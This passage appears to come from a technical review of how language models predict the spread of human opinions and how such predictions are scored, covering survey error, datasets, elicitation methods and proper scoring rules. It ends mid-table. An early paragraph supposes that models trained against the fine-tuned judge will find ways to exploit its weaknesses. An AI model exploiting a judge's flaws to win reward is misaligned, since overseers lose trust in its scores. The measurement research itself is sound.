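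The team then fine-tuned Qwen to put its probability in a bell curve around the expert's score, so that predictions near the score were penalized less than distant ones. They repeated this on five different train-test splits. Ranking error fell on all five, and training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8.

Most of the gain came from bad critiques, especially those written by language models. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. The untrained Qwen scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, and the trained version scored none that high. For 42 equally poor critiques by humans, the share fell from 10% to zero. The original model may have overrated the model-written critiques because their prose was fluent and confident. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because earlier judge models helped select those critiques, so the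 set may favour ones that judge models overrate.

Rewording the critiques did not undo Qwen's improvement, which suggests that it had learned more than to distrust a certain style. With critiques translated into Mandarin, the trained model did worse than the untrained model on two of the five divisions, possibly because the team stopped training too soon. When they trained on one division for twelve passes through the data instead of three, the error fell from 0.076 to 0.053 on English critiques and from 0.084 to 0.055 on Mandarin ones. The untrained model's errors were 0.111 and 0.098. That is a large improvement from only 262 training critiques, though on a single division. The team accepts that the trained model could still be using superficial cues that remain after rewording. They would like to use it to train other models to reason better, and expect those models to find ways to exploit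 its weaknesses.

The judge also has a reference population, and it is very small. Cooper rated nearly every critique in the dataset, so the judge has largely learned to predict how one careful philosopher would mark an argument.

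## Collecting the human judgments and the model's prediction

To test a prediction of 60% on the messages question, a researcher needs to know what share of people answer "wrong" and what share the model predicts. The first figure can be off because people misread questions or click at random, and the second because a single model can produce very different distributions depending on how the researcher asks for them.

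### Disagreement, unclear questions and careless answers

Suppose 40 of 100 respondents say that reading the messages isn't wrong. Most of them may believe it, but some may have pictured a couple who share their passcodes, and a few may not have read the question. Vague instructions can also lead people who agree to give different labels. Khurana and colleagues give the example of annotators labelling "Berlin" in "Berlin decided". If nobody tells them how to treat a city's name that stands for a government, some will mark it as a place and others as an organisation.

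Survey designers can reduce ambiguity by adding missing details, such as whether the phone was locked, and by asking a small pilot group to explain their answers. They add attention checks, such as an item that tells respondents to select a particular option, to catch people who aren't reading. They can also look for suspicious patterns in the answers. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark in which annotators name the emotion in a scenario, flags anyone who gives the same emotion to more than 80% of scenarios. The three annotators each chose a different emotion for 31.3% of the scenarios, and an expert reviewed these because low agreement alone is not evidence of bad work. Removing respondents for disagreeing with the majority would discard opinions the survey was meant to count.

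Careless answers can make a rare view look much more common than it is. If 10% of respondents choose between "wrong" and "not wrong" at random, a view that 5% of people hold shows up as 9.5%, nearly double. A true share of 60% shows up as 59%, which hardly matters.

Even sincere answers can be unstable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants rated six sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming someone would save others, then rated them again 6 to 8 days later. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a dilemma, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale. These judgments were about as stable as other moral judgments in earlier studies. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the share of a group giving each answer may be more stable than individual members' answers. But only asking people twice would show how many of the 40% would give the same answer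 a week later.

Asking for reasons is a more direct way to find mistakes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 language puzzles and explained their labels. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these data to define a personal standard of error, under which an answer is a mistake if the person who gave it later rejects their own explanation. This standard doesn't count people as mistaken merely because others outvoted them, but it can't distinguish a slip from a change of mind.

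Explanations can resolve much apparent disagreement. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026) labelled several features of online comments and gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the feature. They then reviewed their differences, corrected errors and marked answers that could both be correct. After that, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every feature. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the same comment. Disagreement in a moral survey might shrink less, since people who understand a question in the same way can still disagree about what is wrong.

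None of these checks catches a respondent who reads carefully and then lies, which is one reason to look for ways of rewarding honesty.

### How many people to ask

Even if every answer is sincere and careful, a sample will differ from the population by chance. For a share p among n randomly chosen respondents, the typical size of the difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

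When 60% of a population favours an answer, the standard error of the estimated share is about 22 percentage points with 5 respondents, 5 points with 100 and 1.5 points with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many respondents. In a population split 60/40, a majority of a 5-person sample will favour the less popular answer about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time for a 100-person sample.

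Five raters are therefore far too few to judge a model's prediction on one question, but their answers can still be useful for training. If a model learns from 10,000 questions with five raters each, some of the individual shares will be too high and others too low, and the model can learn the overall pattern. Plank suggests that recording the variation in people's answers might even allow training on fewer questions, but leaves open how to balance the number of questions against the number of raters.

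Testing whether one model is closer to human judgments than another takes more raters per question. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to work out how many. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the measure, the test needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, which few test sets have. Adding raters helped more than adding items for this measure, but adding items helped more when the measure was how often each model won. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each of many documents than with two ratings on half as many. Ranking only requires knowing which system is better on average, whereas distributional calibration requires a good estimate of how raters split on each question.

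These figures can be too optimistic if the same people rate many items, because a strict rater will be strict on all of them. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

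Weighting also reduces the precision of a survey. In the invented poll on the messages question, 700 of the 1,000 respondents were under 40, and the firm weighted the two age groups equally. Each younger respondent then counts as 0.71 of a person and each older one as 1.67. Survey statisticians approximate the effective sample size like this:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

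Here the effective sample is about 840 people, so the standard error rises from 1.5 to 1.7 points. If only 50 of the 1,000 had been 40 or over, the effective sample would have been about 190 and the standard error 3.6 points. Weighting is usually worth the larger standard error, but it corrects only for characteristics that the firm has measured. If people who join online panels care less about privacy than others of their age, the weighted share will still be too low, even if more of them answer.

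### The main datasets

Most tests use existing surveys. OpinionQA (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) draws on Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults. GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) combines Pew's international surveys with the World Values Survey. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used the World Values Survey directly and found 144 suitable opinion questions in its latest wave.

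Scruples (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) is closer to the messages question. It has about 625,000 verdicts from Reddit users on who was in the wrong in 32,000 real-life anecdotes. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books, a subject that is neither political nor moral.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest collection, with 20 datasets converted to one multiple-choice format. The datasets cover opinion surveys, personality tests, economic choices and the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

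| Dataset | Whose judgments | People behind each share | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US adults | Usually thousands, fewer for subgroups | One country, ageing answers |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Adults in many countries | Not given, only the shares | Few questions for some countries |
| World Values Survey | Adults in 66 countries and regions | More than 1,000 per country | People may not answer freely in some countries |
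| Scruples | Reddit users | About 20 on average | Volunteers who can see one another's verdicts |
| NYT Book Opinions | 346 US annotators | About 38 per book | Small groups once split by party or sex |
| SimBench | People in more than 130 countries | At least 300 in most surveys, as few as 10 elsewhere | English wording only, 8 of 20 datasets use representative samples |

OpinionQA can show whether a model can predict how Democrats and Republicans differ, and the World Values Survey can do the same for Egypt and Chile. Neither has many questions about everyday conduct. Scruples has many, but its reference population is the users of one forum, who hear only one side of each story. Also, a percentage estimated from 20 verdicts has a standard error of about 11 points.

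SimBench's minimum group sizes matter for the same reason. The standard error is about 3 points with 300 respondents, but about 15 with 10, the minimum SimBench accepts for DICES. SimBench also does not test groups defined by two traits at once, such as women aged 30 to 49, because there would be too few people in each.

In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on the largest recent collection, which has more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 countries. Imam has released neither the data nor the names of the sources.

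### Token probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If the prompt labels the answers A and B, a researcher can read off the probabilities of those two letters, which measure how likely the model is to begin its reply with each one. This is a natural way to get a distribution from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and Hu and colleagues use it for all their base models.

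The method has practical limits. Many companies reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, and some answers take several tokens to write. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that reading off a distribution over 300 airport codes would take 300 to 900 separate passes through a model. Models also tend to favour options in certain positions regardless of content, so a researcher should at least shuffle the order and average the results.

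Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, does more damage because it tends to push nearly all the probability onto one answer. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o target distributions to sample from, the log-probability of its most likely answer was on some targets more than 14 above that of the runner-up, which is odds of over a million to one. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of only ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap is divided by the temperature, so reducing it from 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

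### Repeated sampling

A researcher can also ask the model for one answer at a time and count the replies. Depending on the prompt, this measures how often the model gives each verdict when answering as itself or when playing a member of the reference population. More replies make the estimate more precise. One of the methods in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) takes five replies per question. If a model answered "wrong" 60% of the time, an estimate from five replies would have a standard error of 22 percentage points, the same as an estimate from five raters.

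More replies don't help when the model always gives the same one. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. They traced the problem through OLMo 2, an openly documented model family, by asking each version to sample from known distributions:

| Version of OLMo 2 | Average distance from the target |
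|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example replies | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between replies | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

Further training on ordinary text and code doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the assistant version scored 0.540.

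Randomising the order of the options and the wording of the question makes the model's replies more varied. When Jang and colleagues did this with simulated survey respondents, the error fell by 21%, to about 0.36, but asking the model once for the whole distribution still gave a much lower error.

Base models are better than post-trained models at this kind of role play. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three base models and their post-trained counterparts answer 59 Pew questions about economics as if in an interview, without seeing the answer options. Another model then sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The base models were closer to the human shares in every comparison. They showed differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans at about 70% of their true size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. But by total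 variation distance, the base models beat a guess that gave every answer an equal share in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They did much better by Wasserstein distance, which penalises a wrong answer less if it is close to the right one on an ordered scale.

Simulated respondents can be badly wrong even with recent models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), 43% of real respondents had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. Among simulated respondents, the share was 5% with GPT-5.4-mini, 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28% with Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini put 86% of its simulated respondents in the middle category.

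### Verbalized predictions

The simplest method is to ask the model what percentage of the population will choose each answer. This measures what the model states about the population, not how the model itself would answer. It is also the most accurate method in most comparisons. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports an exception for models trained on data from behavioural experiments. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers pooled its individual answers and last when they asked it for percentages.

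Verbalized predictions improve on token probabilities mostly in the shape of the distribution. Liu and colleagues found that, on the World Values Survey, the two methods were about equally good at identifying a country's most popular answer. But token probabilities were far too concentrated, while verbalized predictions were somewhat flatter than people's real answers. Flat predictions can make a model seem to know more about a population than it does. When the prompt named no country, OLMo 3.1's percentages were closer to Mongolian opinion than to opinion in almost any other country, although the model had seen hardly any Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so a flat distribution is close to them.

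The wording of the prompt also affects the prediction. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that translating prompts into the language of the country concerned brought predictions closer to the survey in over 82% of cases. The effect was smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model they tested. When told to answer as someone from China, it scored 0.895 in English and 0.898 in Chinese, where 1 is a perfect match. Without that instruction, it scored 0.835 in English, so naming the population helped far more than translating the question.

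Models also tend to give round numbers. Imam gave two Claude models the national result for a question and asked about particular groups. The models answered in whole percentages, and in 14–20% of the cases where a group really differed from the national figure, they gave exactly the national figure.

### How Meister and colleagues compared the methods

Meister and colleagues established verbalized prediction as the standard method, but their study is now mostly of historical interest because its models date from 2024 or earlier. They gave five models a survey question and a group, such as Democrats or women, and asked for the group's distribution of answers. Some prompts included only the group's name, while others also included its real answers to five other questions. They used 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, along with their own survey about books.

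They compared token probabilities, verbalized predictions, and a variant of sampling in which the model writes a string of 30 answers (ABBBA...) in a single reply. Unlike with 30 separate requests, the model can balance each new letter against those it has already written. The table gives GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human shares.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Verbalized prediction | 0.229 |
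| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 |
| String of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |

Some of the error for the strings comes from their length, because even thirty answers drawn from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. The raw token probabilities did much worse than a guess made with no information, which means that earlier studies based on them had underestimated how much information models contain about opinion.

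Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess the distribution of answers for OpinionQA and the book survey. On these questions, GPT-4's verbalized predictions were closer to the real answers (0.204 away) than the workers' guesses were (0.250 away). The team didn't find this very encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing what the other political party thinks, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

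The models' predictions also reflected stereotypes. When given only the group's name, the models predicted on average that 13% of Democrats would be very unlikely to read a given book, but the real figure was 33%. Also giving them real answers to similar questions greatly reduced this error.

### Where newer models stand

Verbalized predictions have improved, but it is hard to say by how much because studies use different questions. On the 59 economics questions, Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, was off from the real answers by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.271 for a guess that gives every option an equal share. Across SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested in 2025, was off by 0.191, compared with 0.348 for equal shares. Each model's error was a little over half that of the equal-shares guess.

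Imam reports much smaller errors for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5: about 0.06 on familiar opinion surveys and between 0.03 and 0.04 on new questions. But Imam's prompts included the national result, so the models only had to work out how a group such as older women differs from it. The results therefore can't show how well the models would predict the national result itself. On larger sets of similar questions, repeating the national result gave errors of 0.072 and 0.056. Imam sells a competing model, but it was less accurate than both Claude models on the new questions, so self-interest doesn't explain their good scores.

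Models are still weak at predicting answers to questions that divide people, which are the questions where a distribution is most useful. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are evenly split. Post-training improved predictions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8. A yes-or-no question has that entropy when the answers split roughly 76/24. The messages question, which split 60/40, has an entropy of 0.97.

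This comparison isn't entirely fair to post-trained models. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for base models and verbalized predictions for post-trained ones, so the two groups differed in how their predictions were collected as well as in their training. Also, a predictor that tends to give nearly equal shares would do best on the most divided questions, even if it had no information about them.

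### Whether reasoning helps

In Hu and colleagues' tests, reasoning before answering made almost no difference to how well models predicted people's opinions. On their scale, 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting equal shares for every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without extended reasoning and 39.5 with it. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort, while GPT-4.1 fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when told to think step by step. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning is a poor match for the quick judgments people make in surveys.

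*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that whether reasoning helps depends on how the model learned to reason. The study used datasets on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, and compared models built on the same base model. On the items that divided annotators most, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. But telling the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. Training that rewards a single correct answer may teach a model to look for one where none exists. Neither study included a model from 2026, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

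Another idea is to ask a model for several estimates and combine them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this on tasks such as working out the probability of an illness from a test result. Asking for a weight with each estimate increased the average error on the probability problems by 2.75 percentage points, compared with asking for the estimates alone. Using those weights to average the estimates, instead of counting them equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came almost entirely from asking for the weights. These tasks don't involve predicting human opinion, so the findings apply here only by analogy. Still, anyone who plans to ask for five weighted guesses at the share of people who will answer "wrong" should first compare the results with asking for a single guess.

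## Scoring a predicted distribution

Researchers need a way to score a model's prediction against a set of human answers. Most of the studies described so far used total variation distance, which works well when hundreds of people have answered each question. When only a few have, a model can get a better score by exaggerating the majority than by predicting the true shares. Proper scoring rules, which began with weather forecasts, don't have this problem, and they work even on questions that nobody can ever settle.

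### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and an outcome. The number is usually a loss, so lower is better, but some authors use the opposite convention. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, say that Glenn Brier, in 1950, was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

A rule is proper if forecasters get their lowest expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report gives them a higher expected loss. Some rules that are proper but not strictly proper are of little use for predicting shares. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of the zero-one score, which checks only whether the forecast's top answer came true. This rule is proper because nobody can gain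 by misreporting their top answer, but forecasts of 60% and 90% for the same answer always get the same score.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and for a yes-or-no outcome the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome has probability p but reports q. The loss is (1 − q)² if the outcome happens and q² if it doesn't, so:

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

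= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report q appears only in (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Reporting p is therefore the only way to get the lowest expected loss, which is p(1 − p).

### Treating each answer as an outcome

The proof requires an event that either happens or doesn't, such as the next respondent answering "wrong" when asked about reading a partner's messages. The claim that reading them is wrong is not an event of this kind. If a researcher draws respondents at random from a reference population in which 60% would answer "wrong", each draw has a 60% chance of producing that answer. Each person's answer can therefore count as one outcome, like one day's weather, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true share.

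On the messages question, a forecast of 0.6 has a Brier loss of 0.16 when a respondent answers "wrong" and 0.36 when one answers "not wrong". Its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. For a forecast of 0.9, the two losses are 0.01 and 0.81, and the expected loss is 0.33. The expected losses differ by 0.09, which is the squared error of the 0.9 forecast, (0.9 − 0.6)², as in the proof.

A forecaster who believes that 60% of people will say reading the messages is wrong does best by reporting 0.6, whatever their own credence that it is wrong. The scoring does not depend on whether reading them really is wrong.

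A single answer is weak evidence, though. Six in ten respondents will answer "wrong", and the exaggerated forecast scores better than the true one on each of those answers. The exaggerated forecast still has about a 5% chance of being ahead after 20 answers, and less than a one in a thousand chance after 100. Smaller errors take many more answers to detect. If one model predicts 0.60 and another 0.65, the expected difference in their scores reaches twice its standard error after about 1,500 answers.

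Those answers can be to different questions. Waghmare and Ziegel state a general theorem that covers this case. If the loss is strictly proper and each question comes with one randomly drawn answer, the forecaster who gives the true distribution of answers for every question has the lowest expected loss. So a researcher with one answer to each of 10,000 questions can compare two models' predictions of the shares without observing the shares themselves. But they can't tell which questions a model got wrong, because that takes many answers to the same question.

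The theorem is about expectations, while training uses finite data, but *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) provides some evidence that the idea works in practice. Models trained on labels sampled one at a time did almost as well under proper scoring rules as models trained on the annotators' full distributions. Models trained on the majority vote did substantially worse. However, the loss rose the longer training kept each sampled label before drawing a new one, so the result doesn't show that one permanent label per item would have been enough.

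### Log loss and rare opinions

Log loss, the negative of the log score, is also strictly proper. It is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to the answer that occurred. On the messages question, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected log loss of

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

and a forecast of 0.9 has

−0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.984.

The gap of 0.311 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true shares and the forecast, which for any number of answers is:

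KL divergence = sum over answers of true share × ln(true share ÷ predicted share)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, which is why log loss is strictly proper. The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence is 0.311 if the truth is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.9, but 0.226 if those values are swapped.

Log loss penalizes a model much more heavily than the Brier score does for assigning a near-zero probability to an answer that people give. On the messages question, a forecast of 100% "wrong" has an expected Brier loss of 0.40 but an infinite log loss. This is a practical problem with verbalized predictions, because models tend to use round numbers and may well write 0% for an unpopular option. Researchers can replace the zero with a small probability, but the score then depends on the value they choose. Suppose 2% of people choose an option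 to which the model gave 0%. That option contributes about 0.06 to the divergence if researchers replace the zero with 0.1%, but about 0.38 if they replace it with one in ten billion. The second figure is more than the entire penalty for predicting 90% when the truth was 60%.

The two rules can also rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose 5% of a population thinks an act is acceptable, and one model predicts 1% while another predicts 10%. The first has the smaller squared error (0.0016 against 0.0025), but the second has the smaller KL divergence (0.017 against 0.041). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that the choice of rule has to depend on the application.

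A result that Gneiting and Raftery take from Schervish helps with that choice. Suppose a hospital will adopt a visiting policy only if more than some fraction of patients would accept it. An inaccurate forecast matters to the hospital only if it falls on the wrong side of that threshold. A proper score for a yes-or-no outcome amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over every possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights a threshold t by 1 ÷ (t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. Log loss therefore suits someone who cares whether a view is rare or almost nonexistent, and the Brier score suits someone more interested in whether 55% or 65% of people object.

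### The loss that comes from human disagreement

Even a perfect forecast of the messages question has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 and an expected log loss of 0.673, because respondents disagree with one another. No forecast of the population's answers can remove these losses, since a single percentage can't match both the people who answer "wrong" and the people who don't.

The floor is lower where people agree more. With a 90/10 split, it is 0.09 for the Brier score and 0.325 for log loss. A model that predicts 70% on that question is off by 20 percentage points, but its expected Brier loss is 0.13, which is lower than that of a perfect forecast on the messages question. Raw scores from different datasets are therefore weak evidence of which model predicts better. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations.

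A forecaster who knows something about each respondent can get an expected loss below 0.24. In the invented poll from earlier, someone who knew each respondent's age group could predict 72% for adults under 40 and 48% for older ones, for an expected loss of about 0.226. So age accounts for only about 6% of the loss that looked irreducible, and the rest comes from disagreement within each age group.

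Published Brier scores come in two versions, and on a yes-or-no question one is twice the other. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every answer, so it counts the same error once for "wrong" and once for "not wrong". With this version, the floor for the messages question is 0.48, which is also the probability that two randomly chosen respondents disagree. In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020) treat the probability of disagreement between doctors reading medical images as worth predicting in its own right.

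### Why total variation distance fails on single votes

Against the full human judgment distribution, total variation distance behaves sensibly. On the messages question it is |q − 0.6|, which is smallest when the forecast is 0.6. A single vote, however, is a distribution with 100% on one answer. The distance from the forecast to that vote is 1 minus the probability that the forecast gave to the answer, so its expected value is:

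0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.6 − 0.2q

This falls as q rises to 1, so a model that knows the true split gets its best expected score by predicting that everyone will answer "wrong". The table compares the expected losses on single votes when the true share is 60%.

| Forecast of "wrong" | Brier score | Log loss | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.48 |
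| 75% | 0.263 | 0.727 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.330 | 0.984 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.400 | infinite | 0.40 |

Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same flaw in the linear score, which is the probability a forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Forecasters scored this way have an incentive to overstate the probabilities of the most likely outcomes. Total variation distance on a single vote is 1 minus the linear score.

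Baan and colleagues say that one advantage of their measure, which is based on total variation distance, is that it is a proper scoring rule. This is true in the limited sense that, if the forecast is compared with the full distribution and the forecaster knows that distribution, only an accurate report gets a distance of zero. But a scoring rule usually compares a forecast with an outcome, and when the outcome is one person's answer, the measure is improper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that in the family of divergences that includes total variation, only the KL divergence corresponds to a proper scoring rule.

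A forecaster who is unsure of the shares may also have a reason to report something other than their average estimate, even if the researcher surveys everyone. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how respondents will picture the messages case. They think there is a 60% chance that 90% of people will answer "wrong" and a 40% chance that only 15% will, so they expect a random respondent to answer "wrong" with probability 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected total variation distance of 0.36, but reporting 0.9 lowers it to 0.30. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster minimizes expected total variation by reporting the median of the shares they consider possible, and expected squared error by reporting the mean.

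Scoring a prediction against a survey of intermediate size resembles a problem in climate science, where researchers compare a model's predicted distribution of temperatures with a limited number of observations. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) calls a distance "k-proper" if, among all forecasts, the true distribution has the lowest expected distance from the observed shares in k random observations. Squared error and KL divergence, which both come from proper scoring rules, are k-proper for every k. Other distances may be proper only in the limit as k goes to infinity.

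Total variation is one of these. On a yes-or-no question, the forecast with the lowest expected distance is the median share of yes answers across samples with the same number of respondents. With five respondents, that median is 80% when the true share is 70%, and 100% when the true share is 90%. With 100 respondents, it is always within a point of the true share. Baan and colleagues had 100 votes per item, so this flaw barely affects their results, but on a dataset with five raters per item their measure is likely to favour overconfident models.

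### Correcting for few raters

Squared error doesn't favour exaggeration when there are few raters, but it does make every model look worse than it is. If n people answer a question and the true share is p, the expected squared error of a forecast q against the observed share is:

expected squared error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) ÷ n

The second term is the square of the standard error. With five respondents to the messages question, it is 0.24 ÷ 5 = 0.048, so a perfect forecast would appear to be off by about 22 points.

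To correct for this, a researcher has to estimate p(1 − p) ÷ n without knowing p. The observed share times its complement is slightly too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1) ÷ n, because a small sample tends to look more unanimous than the population. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n exactly compensates:

corrected error = (forecast − observed share)² − observed share × (1 − observed share) ÷ (n − 1)

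The smallest case makes this easy to check. Suppose two people answer the messages question and the model correctly predicts 60%.

| Answers | Probability | Squared error | Correction | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "wrong" | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| One of each | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| Both "not wrong" | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

Individual corrected errors can be negative, but their average for a perfect forecast is zero. The correction is therefore useful mainly for averages over many questions. It needs at least two answers per question, because disagreement can't be measured from one answer.

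Mimori and colleagues proved that this estimator is unbiased for any number of possible answers, and described the uncorrected version as "severely biased". They tested both on artificial data, using a predictor that knew the true probabilities. The corrected estimates were much closer to the correct value of zero, even with only two labels per item.

The correction changes the size of a model's reported error but not how models rank, because it subtracts the same amount from every model scored on the same answers. Averaging the Brier score over individual votes also ranks models the same way as squared error against the observed shares. The two scores differ only by the observed disagreement among the votes, which doesn't depend on the model.

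Total variation distance can't be corrected as easily, because the inflation depends on the forecast. With five respondents and a true share of 60%, the expected distance is 0.166 for a perfect forecast and 0.198 for a forecast of 70%. An error of 10 points therefore adds only about 3 points to the expected distance, and a weak model can score nearly as well as a strong one.

All of this assumes that respondents are independent random draws from the population. Subtracting sampling error won't remove the bias that arises when the same few people rate every question.

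### Ordered answers

The rules so far treat answers as unrelated categories, but many surveys use scales, such as 1 ("fine") to 5 ("very wrong"). On that scale, predicting 4 when someone answers 5 is a smaller mistake than predicting 1.

Suppose a respondent answers 5. One model gave 40% to 5 and 60% to 4, while another gave 40% to 5 and 60% to 1. Log loss is the same for both models, since it uses only the probability of the answer that occurred. The Brier score is also the same, because it doesn't depend on which wrong answer got the 60%.

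The ranked probability score gives the two models different losses. It turns the scale into yes-or-no questions (is the answer 1? is it 2 or lower? 3 or lower? 4 or lower?) and adds up the Brier scores for each. For this respondent, the correct answer to all four is no. The first model gave yes probabilities of 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, so its loss is 0.36. The second gave 0.6 every time, so its loss is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. The total is strictly proper because each Brier score is lowest at the true share for its question, and those shares together determine the distribution. Meteorologists use a continuous version for quantities such as temperature.

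Wasserstein distance also uses these running totals, but adds up the absolute differences instead of the squared ones. The result is the average number of steps people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, the distances to the respondent's answer are 0.6 and 2.4 steps.

Like total variation, Wasserstein distance can favor a wrong forecast when there are few answers, but it rewards a different mistake. If people are spread evenly over the five points of the scale, the true distribution has an expected Wasserstein distance of 1.6 steps on single votes, while a forecast that everyone will answer 3 does better, with 1.2. The ranked probability score correctly favors the true distribution, which gets 0.8 against 1.2 for the forecast of all 3s. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a quantity spread evenly between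 0 and 1. With up to 25 observations, a forecast concentrated on a few evenly spaced points had a lower expected Wasserstein distance than the true distribution. They conclude that the distance encourages forecasts that are too narrow.

Liu and colleagues used Wasserstein distance to compare models with the World Values Survey, whose samples are large enough that this problem hardly affects their results. They divided the distance by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1. GPT-5, the best of their models, scored 0.862 on average, but poor forecasts also get high scores on this scale. In the example with people spread evenly over five answers, a forecast that everyone will choose 3 would score 0.70, even though 80% of people choose another answer.

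Both measures treat every step on the scale as equally large, and someone has to judge whether that is reasonable. The answers also need a clear order. "It depends" might belong between "wrong" and "not wrong", or it might be a refusal to use the scale, in which case the ordinary Brier score is safer.

### Splitting the Brier score

An average Brier score doesn't show why a model did badly. Meteorologists split it into three parts, after grouping together all the cases where the forecaster gave the same probability:

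Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the outcome occurred in each group. Despite the name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far those group frequencies are from the overall frequency. Higher is better because it means the forecaster separated cases where the outcome was common from cases where it was rare. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, and it is the same for every forecaster.

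In the earlier pair of questions, 90% of people answer "wrong" to the first and 30% to the second. If each question has the same number of respondents, the overall frequency of "wrong" is 60% and uncertainty is 0.24.

| Predictions for the two questions | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
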